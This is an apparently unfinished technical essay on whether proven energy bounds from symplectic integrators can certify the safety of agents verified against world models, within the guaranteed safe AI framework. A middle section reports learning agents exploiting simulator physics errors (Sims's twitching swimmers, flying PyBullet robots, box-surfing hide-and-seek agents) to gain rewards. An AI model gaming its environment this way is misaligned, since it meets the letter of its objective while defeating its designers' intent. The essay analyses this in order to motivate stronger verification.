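# What a guaranteed energy bound certifies about an agent verified against a world model

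## The safety claim and the energy bound offered for it

Engineers usually test a robot's controller in simulation before they let it move a real machine. Formal verification goes further and aims to prove that no run of the simulation can end in harm, including the runs nobody tried. For machines that move, such a proof could use an energy bound, which is a proven limit on how much energy the simulated machine and the things around it can have. A bound could help because a body with little energy cannot hit hard, and a ball without the energy to climb over a ledge stays behind it.

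The agent is the controller being checked, whether an engineer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it. The world model is the description of the environment used to check the agent. It may be a handwritten physics simulator or a predictor trained on recorded data.

### The form of the claim

From every allowed start, under every action the agent may take, the model stays out of harmful states for the whole horizon. That is the claim to be judged, and the horizon is simply the length of time for which someone makes it. In symbols:

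$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall u \in U,\ \forall t \in [0,T]:\quad x(t;\,x_0,u) \notin B$$

$X_0$ is the set of allowed starting states, $U$ the set of permitted action sequences, $T$ the horizon and $B$ the set of harmful states. The expression $x(t; x_0, u)$ stands for the state the model reaches at time $t$ from starting state $x_0$ under action sequence $u$.

For a robot arm that puts away dishes, the allowed starts might be all positions in which the arm is at rest above the counter. The permitted actions might be any motor commands within a torque limit. The harmful states might be those in which the hand moves faster than a set speed while within reach of a person. The horizon could be a working day.

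A claim about every permitted action covers every possible policy, so nobody needs to understand the neural network that picks the commands, and the proof still holds if the network is retrained. But such a claim is often false. An arm strong enough to be useful can usually hurt someone if it may do anything its motors allow, and the engineer then has to narrow the permitted actions until the claim is true. One bad simulation run is enough to refute the claim, but no finite number of good runs can prove it when the starting states and actions form a continuum.

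### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a general framework for claims of this kind. They argued that experiments alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure and conditions of use drift from test conditions. Their alternative has three components. A world model describes how the agent's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model.

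In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some things are too uncertain to assign a probability to. For a person walking through the kitchen, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check all of them. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. For the kitchen claim, the number is 1 if no run enters the harmful set and 0 otherwise.

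Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component. On their scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, while models that engineers write by hand for a known environment can reach level 4 or 5. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and they count only the top three levels as strong. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. An energy argument is attractive partly because, when it works, people can check a few lines of mechanics instead of a search through millions of states.

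The framework is still a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among the methods to develop. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on the idea, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised ones. It would also extend its tools beyond their first target, software control of physical machinery. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann put the money moved into tooling at £18 million and judged that timely international agreement on mathematical gatekeepers for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme now puts cybersecurity first, lists robots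 in human environments among possible later applications, and ends in 2027.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposed that a verifier should certify both that the agent meets its specification in the model and how closely the model matches the environment. An energy bound mostly concerns the first, as the mechanics of a single spring show.

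### Energy, time steps and integrators

Suppose a one-kilogram mass slides without friction at the end of a spring. Its total energy is the sum of its kinetic energy, which comes from its motion, and the potential energy stored in the stretched or compressed spring. This total is called the Hamiltonian, written $H$, and is a function of the position $q$ and the momentum $p$ (mass times velocity). If nothing else acts on the mass, energy shifts between the two forms but the total stays constant. With a spring stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a mass pulled out ten centimetres and released from rest has a total energy of half a joule and a top speed of one metre per second.

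A simulator advances the state in jumps of a fixed length $h$, the time step, using a rule called the integrator. In the simplest rule, Euler's method, the simulator computes the current velocity and force and assumes that both stay constant until the next step. *Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) applies this method to the same system. For the spring, it multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2k/m$ at every step, where $k$ is the stiffness and $m$ the mass. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, the factor is 1.01, so the half joule grows to 1.35 joules after one simulated second and to more than 10,000 joules after ten, enough to move the mass at about 145 metres per second.

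A small change in the rule cures this. The simulator first updates the momentum, and then uses the new momentum, not the old one, to update the position. This is the simplest symplectic integrator, a kind of integrator that preserves the geometric structure of frictionless mechanics. It does not keep $H$ exactly constant, but on the spring it exactly conserves a close relative, the modified energy:

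$$\tilde{H} = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}kq^2 - \frac{hk}{2m}\,q\,p$$

The first two terms are the kinetic and potential energy, which add up to $H$. The third is a correction that shrinks with the time step. For the same spring and the same 0.01-second step, the correction never exceeds 5% of $H$. The simulated energy therefore oscillates between about 0.47 and 0.53 joules without drifting, however long the simulation runs.

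Most systems are more complicated than a spring, and conservation is only approximate for them. But *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021) states the general result that the energy error stays within a narrow band for exponentially long times if the motion stays in a bounded region.

### Why a verifier wants the bound

A numerical error that averages out over ordinary motion may not average out when an optimizer searches for high scores. Reinforcement learning, which improves an agent by trial and reward, will find and exploit the smallest inaccuracies in a simulator's physics, a failure that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes as well known.

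The classic case is Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures built from connected blocks. An evolutionary algorithm shaped their bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion. Some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The integration errors accumulated and gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring shows why fast twitching would help. The energy gain per step grows with $k/m$, the square of the frequency, so a part that oscillates ten times faster gains a hundred times as much.

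A later case is less well documented. On the forum of PyBullet, a physics simulator popular in robot learning, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, reported that a simulated humanoid trained with a reward for curiosity ended up flying. Another user had tried to teach a four-legged robot to jump and got the same result. A third said their robot took off whenever it began to fall over. Erwin Coumans, the site's administrator, listed joint limits, excessive torques and too large a time step among the possible causes, and advised smaller torques and a smaller step. The posts are good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but they only weakly support any explanation of it, because nobody in the thread measured the energy or identified the cause.

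The robot that took off when it started to fall is the most worrying case for verification. If the specification were "the torso never hits the floor", this robot might well satisfy it in the simulator by taking off, which no real robot can rely on.

Errors that destroy energy are just as bad for a safety claim, and they attract less attention because they don't send objects flying. A variant of Euler's method that uses the force and velocity at the end of each step divides the spring's energy by 1.01 per step, whereas the ordinary method multiplies it by 1.01. After ten simulated seconds the mass has practically stopped, while a real frictionless one would still be moving at up to a metre per second. Anyone who used that simulator to check for dangerous speeds would pass an unsafe system.

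Developers normally patch exploits, but patching has not ended the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents playing hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine learned to "surf" on boxes and push ramps out through the walls after the researchers had closed an earlier loophole. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that the underlying problem in such cases is the designer's wrong assumption about the simulated physics, rather than the bug itself. Designers often make such assumptions without noticing, and the agent exploits them.

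A proven energy bound rules out even exploits that nobody has yet seen, as long as they work by creating energy. It does not rule out other exploits, because a ramp, for example, can slip through a wall without any gain in energy.

### Three statements about energy

Talk of "energy conservation" in a simulator can refer to any of three statements:

- The simulator conserves its modified energy.
- The physical energy, computed from the simulated positions and momenta, stays bounded.
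- The energy of the real system stays bounded.

People slide from one to the next easily, and the spring is enough to show that none of them implies the one after it.

If the symplectic rule runs with a time step of 0.21 seconds instead of 0.01, the modified energy $\tilde{H}$ still remains exactly constant, because the algebra that conserves it does not depend on the step size. But the correction term is now large enough to cancel the other two terms, and the motion grows without bound. The physical energy soon grows by a factor of about 3.5 at every step, while the modified energy stays at half a joule. Conservation of the modified energy is therefore useful only with a proof that it stays close to the physical energy.

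With the small step, the simulated energy stays below 0.53 joules. But if the real spring has a stiffness of 150 newtons per metre instead of 100, it holds 0.75 joules when pulled out by the same ten centimetres. The simulator has accurately solved the wrong equations. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) points out that simulators are software and can contain mistyped constants, missing terms and integrators swapped for speed. One of its examples is a linked pendulum whose second link has a mass of 1.3 where the specification has 1.0. Such a simulator still conserves energy, but it is the energy of a different pendulum. In the paper's experiments, a wrong parameter changed the algebraic relations among the simulated states, whereas a different integrator or step size left them intact. An engineer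 can therefore test for the difference between model error and integration error.

The gap can be wider with a learned world model. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings almost never predicted a fall, and policies trained inside them fell in all 80 test episodes in physics. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. It adds that a physics simulator may at least come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, which a verifier can check.

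The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this gap, since its guarantees hold relative to the model. They account for model error with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then an agent that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At a thousand steps per second and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the guaranteed probability falls from 94% after one minute to less than 3% after an hour. A bound on the modified energy that holds for an exponentially long time does not slow this decline, because it concerns the integrator's error and not the model's.

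The spring example also leaves out the agent. No outside force pushes the mass and nothing blocks it, whereas a robot's motors continually add energy and its hands touch things. Whether a conserved modified energy implies a bounded real one therefore depends on the choice of time step, the work the agent does, the treatment of contact, and how well the model matches the machine. The following sections examine each of these, along with what a bound on energy implies about where things can go and how hard they can hit.

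## Establishing the energy bound for the simulator

The spring's modified energy fits on one line, but few systems are that simple. For pendulums, robot arms and planets, numerical analysts use backward error analysis. They look for equations of motion that the simulated states solve exactly or almost exactly, rather than measuring how far those states lie from the true solution. If those equations also describe frictionless motion, they have a conserved energy, and the simulated states conserve it exactly or almost exactly too.

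### From one time step to a nearby equation

In units where the mass and the spring stiffness are both one, the true equations of motion are $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = -q$, where a dot means a rate of change. After a short time $h$, the position becomes $q + hp - \tfrac12 h^2 q$ and the momentum becomes $p - hq - \tfrac12 h^2 p$, apart from terms of size $h^3$. The symplectic rule, which updates the momentum first, gives $q + hp - h^2 q$ and $p - hq$. Its errors are therefore $-\tfrac12 h^2 q$ in position and $+\tfrac12 h^2 p$ in momentum.

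A small change to the equations accounts for the miss:

$$\dot q = p - \tfrac{h}{2}\,q, \qquad \dot p = -q + \tfrac{h}{2}\,p$$

The exact solution of these equations agrees with the simulator's step up to terms of size $h^3$. What mismatch remains determines a further correction of size $h^2$, and so on. Writing $y$ for position and momentum together and $f$ for the true right-hand side, the result is a series, the modified equation:

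$$\dot y = f(y) + h f_1(y) + h^2 f_2(y) + \dots$$

*Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators* (Reich, 1999) uses this recursion to define the terms for any smooth rule that computes the next state from the current one.

Equations of motion are Hamiltonian if they follow from an energy function $H$ through $\dot q = \partial H/\partial p$ and $\dot p = -\partial H/\partial q$, and such equations conserve $H$. The corrected spring equations are Hamiltonian because they follow from $\tfrac12 p^2 + \tfrac12 q^2 - \tfrac{h}{2}qp$, which is the spring's modified energy with stiffness and mass set to one.

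Euler's method fails the test. Its step gives $q + hp$ and $p - hq$, so the corrected equations are $\dot q = p + \tfrac{h}{2}q$ and $\dot p = -q + \tfrac{h}{2}p$. Both extra terms push the state away from the origin, and no energy function produces them. They cause the growth that leaves the simulated mass moving at 145 metres per second.

### Why symplectic rules keep an energy

The two rules differ in whether they preserve area. Each state of the spring is a point in a plane, with position on one axis and momentum on the other, and a small set of starting states forms a patch. Frictionless motion may distort the patch but preserves its area. The symplectic rule does the same, because its correction squeezes the patch in one direction as much as it stretches it in the other. Euler's method stretches the patch in both directions, so its area grows. With several moving parts, a symplectic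 rule preserves the sum of these areas over all pairs of position and momentum.

Reich's proof applies this idea to every term of the series. Suppose the modified equation, cut off after some term, is Hamiltonian. Its exact solution is then a symplectic map, and so is the simulator's step. When two such maps barely change the state, the leading difference between them is always a Hamiltonian correction. Adding this correction keeps the equation Hamiltonian, and the argument repeats for the next term. The energy functions of all the terms add up to the modified energy $\tilde H$. Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017), in *Dynamics, Numerical Analysis, and Some Geometry*, note that in general the argument gives an energy function only locally, but for the common symplectic rules $\tilde H$ exists wherever $H$ does.

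A simulator described in its documentation as "volume-preserving" or "time-reversible" does not necessarily have an energy bound. *On Energy Conservation of the Simplified Takahashi–Imada Method* (Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel, 2008) studies a rule that preserves volume in the space of states and works the same forwards and backwards in time, but is not symplectic for more than one moving part. The rule's energy error can stay small, but it can also drift steadily or wander like a random walk, growing with the square root of time.

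### Cutting off the series and adding up the errors

Hairer and Lubich point out in *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* that the series usually diverges. Reich's bound on the $N$th term grows roughly like $(Nh/a)^N$, where $a$ depends on the forces. With $a = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the bounds fall from 0.1 for the first term to about 0.026 for the fourth, then rise to 1 for the tenth and about a million for the twentieth. It is sensible to stop near $N \approx a/(eh)$, where the bound is smallest, at $e^{-a/(eh)}$.

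What remains after the cut is a tiny mismatch in each step. According to Gauckler and colleagues, Benettin and Giorgilli proved in 1994 that

$$\|\Phi_h(y) - \tilde\varphi_h(y)\| \le C\,h\,e^{-c/h}$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the simulator's step and $\tilde\varphi_h$ is the exact solution of the cut-off equation after time $h$. The constants $C$ and $c$ depend on the forces and the region of states, but not on the time step.

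The exact solution of the cut-off equation conserves $\tilde H$, so one step of the simulator can change $\tilde H$ by no more than a constant times $h\,e^{-c/h}$. Adding these changes over $n$ steps gives a total of at most a constant times $nh\,e^{-c/h}$, even if every error has the same sign. Since $nh$ is the simulated time, the total stays below a constant times $e^{-c/2h}$ until the simulated time reaches $e^{c/2h}$.

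The final step returns to the physical energy. A method has order $r$ if its error in one step is of size $h^{r+1}$, and for such a method $\tilde H$ differs from $H$ by at most a constant times $h^r$. This gives the theorem:

$$|H(y_n) - H(y_0)| \le C' h^r \qquad \text{for all } nh \le e^{c/2h}$$

The physical energy may oscillate within a band of width $C'h^r$, but it cannot leave the band before the time limit. Halving the step narrows the band to a quarter of its width for a method of order two. It also squares the time limit, for example from a thousand time units to a million.

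### Leapfrog on a spring

Leapfrog, also called the Störmer–Verlet method, is the standard symplectic rule of order two. In its drift-kick-drift form, the simulator moves the position for half a step at the current momentum. It then updates the momentum for a full step, using the force at the new position, and moves the position for the remaining half step. In the units chosen above, the step length is $\tau = \omega h$, the real time step times the spring's frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$. One full step gives

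$$q' = \left(1 - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\right)q + \tau\left(1 - \tfrac{\tau^2}{4}\right)p, \qquad p' = -\tau q + \left(1 - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\right)p$$

Now work out $q'^2 + (1 - \tau^2/4)\,p'^2$. The terms in $qp$ cancel. The coefficient of $q^2$ is $(1-\tau^2/2)^2 + \tau^2(1-\tau^2/4)$, which equals 1, and the same factor multiplies $(1-\tau^2/4)\,p^2$. Leapfrog therefore conserves

$$q^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{\tau^2}{4}\right)p^2$$

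exactly. The modified energy is this quantity times a number that depends only on $\tau$. McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel (2001), in *On the Nonlinear Stability of Symplectic Integrators*, use the same example and note that the series for $\tilde H$ converges here for $\tau$ below 2, which makes the spring an exception.

If the mass starts at rest at position $q_0$, the conserved quantity is $q_0^2$. When the mass passes the centre, $p^2$ can be as large as $q_0^2/(1-\tau^2/4)$. The true energy therefore rises by at most the fraction

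$$\frac{1}{1-\tau^2/4} - 1 = \frac{\tau^2}{4 - \tau^2}$$

Hairer and colleagues give the same formula for the kick-drift-kick form of leapfrog, which interchanges the roles of position and momentum. In this form, a mass released from rest loses energy as it moves towards the centre.

At $\tau = 0.1$, which corresponds to the one-kilogram spring with a step of a hundredth of a second, the energy under leapfrog rises by at most 0.25%. The simpler symplectic rule let the energy vary by about 5% in the same case, and leapfrog needs no more force calculations per step. At $\tau = 1$ the limit on the rise is 33%. At $\tau = 2$ the momentum term in the conserved quantity vanishes, and the momentum grows without bound unless the mass starts exactly at the centre. Above $\tau = 2$ the states lie on hyperbolas instead of ellipses, and the motion grows exponentially unless it starts on one particular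 line, in which case it decays to zero.

Popular simulators can have wide energy bands. The pendulum in Gymnasium, a library of standard test problems for reinforcement learning, uses a first-order rule. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, measured an energy oscillation of about 12% in this pendulum, without long-term drift. This is about the size one would expect, because small swings have a frequency of about 3.9 radians per second and the default time step is 0.05 seconds, so $\tau$ is about 0.19 and the correction term in $\tilde H$ can reach about a tenth of the energy. Leapfrog with the same step would keep the variation for small swings below 1%. With the existing rule, a 10% safety margin on the energy would be too small even if the simulator's equations were perfect.

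### Where the bound fails

The exponential time limit applies only to analytic forces, which have a convergent power series around every point. Ideal springs and gravity satisfy this away from collisions. If a force has only finitely many well-behaved derivatives, the modified equation has only finitely many usable terms. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, quote the bound for this case:

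$$|E(T) - E(0)| \le C h^2 + C_N h^N T, \qquad T \le h^{-N}$$

$E$ is the total energy, $T$ the simulated time and $N$ the number of usable derivatives. The first term is the familiar band and the second is a drift. With $N = 4$, halving the step only quadruples the time the drift takes to reach the size of the band. A force that switches on abruptly, as in a collision, and a hard limit on speed both have too few derivatives for even this weaker bound. Bao discarded every pendulum run that reached the simulator's speed limit, because clipping the speed breaks energy conservation.

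This condition is hard to check for neural networks that predict forces, because their error on ordinary test data does not show whether they will conserve energy in a simulation. Fu and colleagues trained several versions of a network that computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms, changing one design choice at a time, and ran simulations with each. One version considered only a limited number of neighbours per atom, so the predicted energy jumped whenever one atom replaced another on the neighbour list. Its average force error on crystal data was 44.1 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, against 44.0 for the standard version, but it failed to conserve energy. Another version predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. Its error was slightly lower, at 43.6, and its energy also drifted.

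Both the architecture and the training of such networks can affect drift. Fu and colleagues also lost energy conservation when they removed the smooth cutoff, the function that gradually fades out distant atoms. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that, in its own comparisons, drift depended mainly on whether training had finished, not on the form of the cutoff. A checkpoint from unfinished training drifted more than a hundred times as much as the finished network with the same design. These findings are compatible because removing a smooth cutoff is a bigger change than choosing between cutoffs. But since drift can vary this much within one design, a smooth architecture doesn't guarantee low drift, and a verifier needs bounds on the derivatives of the particular trained network.

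In *From Evaluation to Design*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer a check that takes less computation than long simulations. They stretch and compress single bonds in 485 molecules and look for false bumps and dips in the predicted energy. The results correlate strongly with the stability of full simulations, but Liu and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient.

Some learned world models have no equations of motion to correct. Bao trained three copies of DreamerV3, a model that predicts future video frames, on recordings of the pendulum. Each copy learned an internal quantity that closely tracked the energy. This quantity stayed nearly constant while the model received real frames but drifted when the model predicted on its own. Pulling it back towards its starting value reduced the prediction error over 50 steps by about 3%, although in one of the three copies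 some random corrections worked better. No theorem of the kind above covers such a model, because it has no integrator with a known structure.

The energy bound assumes a constant time step $\tau$, because the quantity that leapfrog conserves depends on $\tau$. Suppose a simulator uses steps of 0.01 seconds while the one-kilogram mass moves towards the centre, and very short steps while it moves outwards. Each inward swing adds about 0.25% to the energy and the outward swing does not remove it, so the energy doubles in about 87 seconds. This pattern is artificial, but Gauckler and colleagues report that standard automatic step control loses all the benefits of symplectic rules. Reich describes how to fix this by rescaling time so that equal steps in the new time are short steps in the original time where the forces are strong, while keeping the equations Hamiltonian.

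The constant $c$ is inversely proportional to the highest frequency in the system, $\omega$, so the product of that frequency and the step size, $\omega h$, must be small. Hairer, in *Long-time integration of non-stiff and oscillatory Hamiltonian systems*, notes that the theory gives no information when $\omega h$ is near one. If the system includes a stiff rubber pad that vibrates at 1,000 radians per second, the simulator must therefore use steps well below a millisecond, even if the pad always holds very little energy.

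Leapfrog remains stable on the spring up to $\tau = 2$, but a nonlinear system can require a smaller step. In the Hénon–Heiles system, a standard test problem in which a particle moves in a two-dimensional bowl, McLachlan and colleagues found that leapfrog loses stability at a step of about 0.9, even though the particle's small oscillations have frequency one. Other techniques give long-time bounds with larger steps when the fast vibrations come from linear springs and the step avoids certain resonances. Hairer's *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration* lists the case of fully nonlinear vibrations as open.

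**The simulated motion must stay in a fixed region.** The constants hold only on a compact set, which is a closed and bounded region of positions and momenta. Using the energy bound to prove that a run stays inside this region would be circular without a further argument. A run can leave, as simulations of the Hénon–Heiles bowl show. The bowl's rim has three low points at an energy of 1/6, and a real particle inside the bowl with exactly this energy never gets out. McLachlan and colleagues simulated two such particles with leapfrog. One started at the centre, moving, and stayed in the bowl even with a step of 0.75. The other started at rest near the rim and escaped with a step of only 0.1.

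The modified energy explains the difference. For a particle of unit mass with potential energy $V$, drift-kick-drift leapfrog has

$$\tilde H \approx H + h^2\left(\tfrac{1}{12}|\nabla V|^2 - \tfrac{1}{24}\,p^{\top} V''\, p\right)$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the potential and $V''$ its curvature. At the low points of the rim the slope and the momentum are zero, so the height of the barrier does not change. The particle at rest starts on a slope, which lifts its modified energy about 0.0005 above the barrier. The moving particle starts at the centre, where the curvature term puts it about 0.008 below. A margin of less than half a per cent in the starting energy would have kept the first particle in.

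The theorem covers a closed system, which moves without inputs. Motors change the energy by doing work, and *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) cautions against judging driven systems by closed-system energy conservation alone.

**Exact solution of each step.** The inertia of a robot arm depends on its joint angles, so its kinetic energy depends on position as well as momentum. Symplectic rules then generally define the next state by an equation that the computer must solve at every step. A common way is fixed-point iteration, in which the computer puts its latest guess back into the equation and repeats. Gajdoš, Brichta and Kučera (2026), in *Symplectic Error of Implicit Symplectic Integrators*, worked out what happens if it stops after $M$ rounds. The rule is then only approximately symplectic, the modified equation is Hamiltonian only up to a fixed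 number of terms, and the best general bound becomes

$$|H(y_n) - H(y_0)| = O(h) + O(t\,h^M)$$

With $h = 0.01$, three rounds and constants of similar size, the drift can equal the band after about 10,000 time units. Each additional round multiplies that time by 100.

Gajdoš and colleagues tested this on a charged particle in the magnetic field of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. Over three million steps, the energy error eventually grew when the solver stopped after two or three rounds. The error stayed bounded in a variant of the method whose equations the computer could solve directly. A simulator's documentation may therefore correctly describe its method as symplectic even though the default solver settings prevent the simulation from being symplectic.

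Rounding is a smaller version of the same problem. An eight-hour working day at a thousand steps per second has 28.8 million steps. If every step adds a rounding error of one part in $10^{16}$ of the energy, which is typical of double precision, the total is a few parts in a billion. In single precision, which simulators on graphics processors often use, the error per step is about six parts in $10^8$. If these errors all had the same sign, they would add up to more than the whole energy. They normally mostly cancel, but a proof has to show that they do.

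### From the theorem to a number

The theorem establishes that the constants exist, but a safety case needs their values. Reich gives explicit ones. He sets the exponent $c$ to $R/(300\,e\,M)$, where $M$ bounds how fast the state can change and $R$ measures how far the force formulas extend into the complex numbers before that bound fails. For the unit spring, $R/M$ is below one, so $c$ is below 1/815. At $\tau = 0.1$, the bound on the mismatch in one step is about twenty times the largest distance the state could move in that step, so it is worthless. To reduce the exponential factor to two parts in a billion, the one-kilogram spring would need time steps of about six microseconds. Yet the direct calculation shows exact conservation with steps more than a thousand times longer. Reich calls the constants "rather pessimistic", and the theorem by itself is a poor source of numerical bounds.

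Engineers can instead measure the modified energy during a run. The physical energy is a poor guide to slow drift, because an oscillation of 12% easily hides a drift of 1%. Skeel and colleagues found a way to compute $\tilde H$ without writing out its series. The simulator carries one extra number $\beta$, which it updates at each step from the potential energy and its slope. At any moment,

$$\tilde H = \tfrac12\left(p\cdot\dot q - q\cdot\dot p - \dot\beta\right)$$

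where the dots mean rates of change along the smooth curve that runs through the simulated states. Skeel and colleagues estimated these rates from the current state and stored earlier ones.

Moan and Niesen (2013) simplified the estimate in *On an asymptotic method for computing the modified energy for symplectic methods*. They computed each rate from pairs of states one step away on either side, then two steps away, and so on, and combined the results so that successive errors cancel. They proved that the remaining error in $\tilde H$ is exponentially small if the number of pairs is well chosen. They tested the method on a pendulum, a planetary orbit and the Hénon–Heiles system, using 120-digit arithmetic to make rounding error negligible. The drift scaled as $e^{-c/h}$ with the time step $h$, as the theory predicts.

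In their tests, fourth-order methods had the same exponent $c$ as leapfrog and drifted three to four times as much, despite needing more computation per step. They narrow the band in which the physical energy oscillates, so the better choice of simulator depends on whether the oscillation or the drift is the problem. In the planetary orbit, the modified energy jumped whenever the planet came close to the sun, then almost returned to its earlier value. A check that sampled the energy only between these approaches would miss the largest errors.

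A measured run is good evidence that a simulator's settings are sound, and it can expose a clipped speed or an inaccurate solver, but it does not cover unmeasured runs. Moan and Niesen's planetary orbits became unstable beyond a critical elongation that depended on the time step, so a test on a nearly circular orbit would not have revealed the instability. Even for the spring, a single run can understate how much the energy can rise. At $\tau = 1$, a mass released from rest passes through only six states before repeating, and its energy never rises by more than 25%. At $\tau = 0.99$, it fills the whole ellipse, and the rise comes arbitrarily close to 32%.

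To cover all runs, a verifier has to bound the change in $\tilde H$ over one step for every state in the region and multiply by the number of steps. A fixed horizon makes this easier, because the guarantee doesn't have to hold for exponentially long times. Hairer shows that keeping the corrections to leapfrog up to $h^{2N}$ gives an accumulated drift of size $\omega t\,(\omega h)^{2N+1}$. For a frequency of 10 radians per second, a step of 0.01 seconds and eight hours of motion, $\omega t$ is 288,000. Four corrections then bring the drift to about 0.0003, well below the 0.01 that $(\omega h)^2$ gives for the scale of the band, provided the constants are close to one. Often they are not, so they have to be computed for each machine from bounds on the derivatives of its forces.

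## Turning the energy bound into a bound on reachable states

A limit on energy also limits where things can go, because kinetic energy is never negative. If the total energy of a machine is at most $E$, then its potential energy is at most $E$ as well:

$$\frac{|p|^2}{2m} + V(q) \le E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(q) \le E$$

The states with energy at most $E$ form a sublevel set. If the energy never exceeds $E$, this set contains the reachable set, the set of all states the system can reach within the horizon.

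Hairer uses the example of a double well with potential energy $V(q) = \tfrac12(q^2-1)^2$, which has valleys at $q = 1$ and $q = -1$ and a hill of height 0.5 between them. A particle of unit mass that starts in the right-hand valley with an energy of 0.32 can only reach positions between about 0.45 and 1.34. The inequality $V(q) \le 0.32$ also allows the mirror-image positions on the left, but the particle doesn't have enough energy to cross the hill. The verifier therefore only needs to consider the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the starting point.

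This limits position only if the connected piece is bounded. One can prove that it is, without knowing its exact shape, by finding a closed surface around the start on which the potential energy is everywhere greater than $E$, such as the rim of a bowl with a ball in it. For an arm with seven joints, the surface has six dimensions, and finding the minimum potential energy on it can be a hard optimisation problem, but a proven lower bound greater than $E$ is enough.

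### A circular argument and its repair

The energy theorem doesn't yet justify any of this for a simulated particle, because it assumes that the run stays in a compact set, which the verifier wants to prove. Some theorems place the condition on the true system instead. *Some stability properties of Hamiltonian Poisson integrators* (2025) requires that the states with the same conserved quantities as the start form a compact set, which one can check before simulating anything. It covers only integrable systems, which have enough conserved quantities to make their motion regular. Hairer and Lubich (2004), in *Symmetric multistep methods over long times*, studied integrators that compute each position from several earlier ones. They assume that the simulated positions stay in a compact set, then remark that their energy theorem ensures this if the sets of positions with $V(q) \le \mu$ are compact.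 This argument avoids circularity if one considers the first step at which a run could leave the set.

Let $E_0$ be the highest energy of any allowed start, and choose a somewhat higher level $E_1$. Let $K$ be the connected piece of the sublevel set $H \le E_1$ that contains the allowed starts. The verifier then computes three numbers:

- $\delta$, the largest difference between the modified energy $\tilde H$ and the physical energy $H$, on $K$ and a border one step wide around it
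- $\eta$, the most by which one step from a state in $K$ can change $\tilde H$
- $D$, the distance from $K$ to the nearest other piece of the same sublevel set

For a run of $N$ steps, the argument needs two conditions. No step that starts in $K$ may move the state as far as $D$, and the energies must satisfy

$$E_0 + 2\delta + N\eta \le E_1$$

Suppose some run leaves $K$, and step $n$ is the first to end outside it. Every earlier state was in $K$, so the constants applied to all of them and $\tilde H$ has risen by at most $n\eta$. Converting from $H$ to $\tilde H$ at the start and back at step $n$ adds at most $\delta$ each time, so the physical energy is still at most $E_1$. The new state is therefore in the sublevel set but not in $K$, so it lies in another piece, at least $D$ away. No single step can go that far, so no run leaves $K$.

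The condition on $D$ is needed because a simulated particle has a position only at the end of each step, so a long enough step can put it on the far side of a hill it doesn't have the energy to climb. Real motion doesn't need the condition, because a real particle has to pass through every point along the way.

An example is the double well, simulated by drift-kick-drift leapfrog with a step of 0.1, starting energies up to 0.32 and an outer level of 0.4. The piece $K$ covers positions from about 0.32 to 1.38, and a gap of 0.65 separates it from its mirror image. One step moves the particle by only about 0.1, so it cannot jump the gap. The leading correction in $\tilde H$ makes $2\delta$ slightly less than 0.02, which leaves about 0.06 of the 0.08 between the two energy levels for the higher corrections and the accumulated drift.

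A steep potential does not guarantee that these conditions hold. *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010) notes that leapfrog with a fixed step is unstable for large starting values if the potential grows faster than the square of the distance. The double well grows like the fourth power. A real particle released from rest at $q = 15$ never gets further than 15 from the centre. With the same leapfrog rule and a step of 0.1, the simulated particle is at $-18.6$ after one step and beyond 1,300 after two. The sublevel set is bounded, but the force is so strong that $\delta$ and the length of a step are far too large for the argument to apply.

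### Starting exactly at the height of the barrier

If a particle starts with just the energy of the barrier, there is no room for $2\delta$. McLachlan and colleagues examined this case in the Hénon–Heiles system, which Michel Hénon and Carl Heiles introduced in 1964 as a simplified model of a star's motion in a galaxy. Its potential energy is

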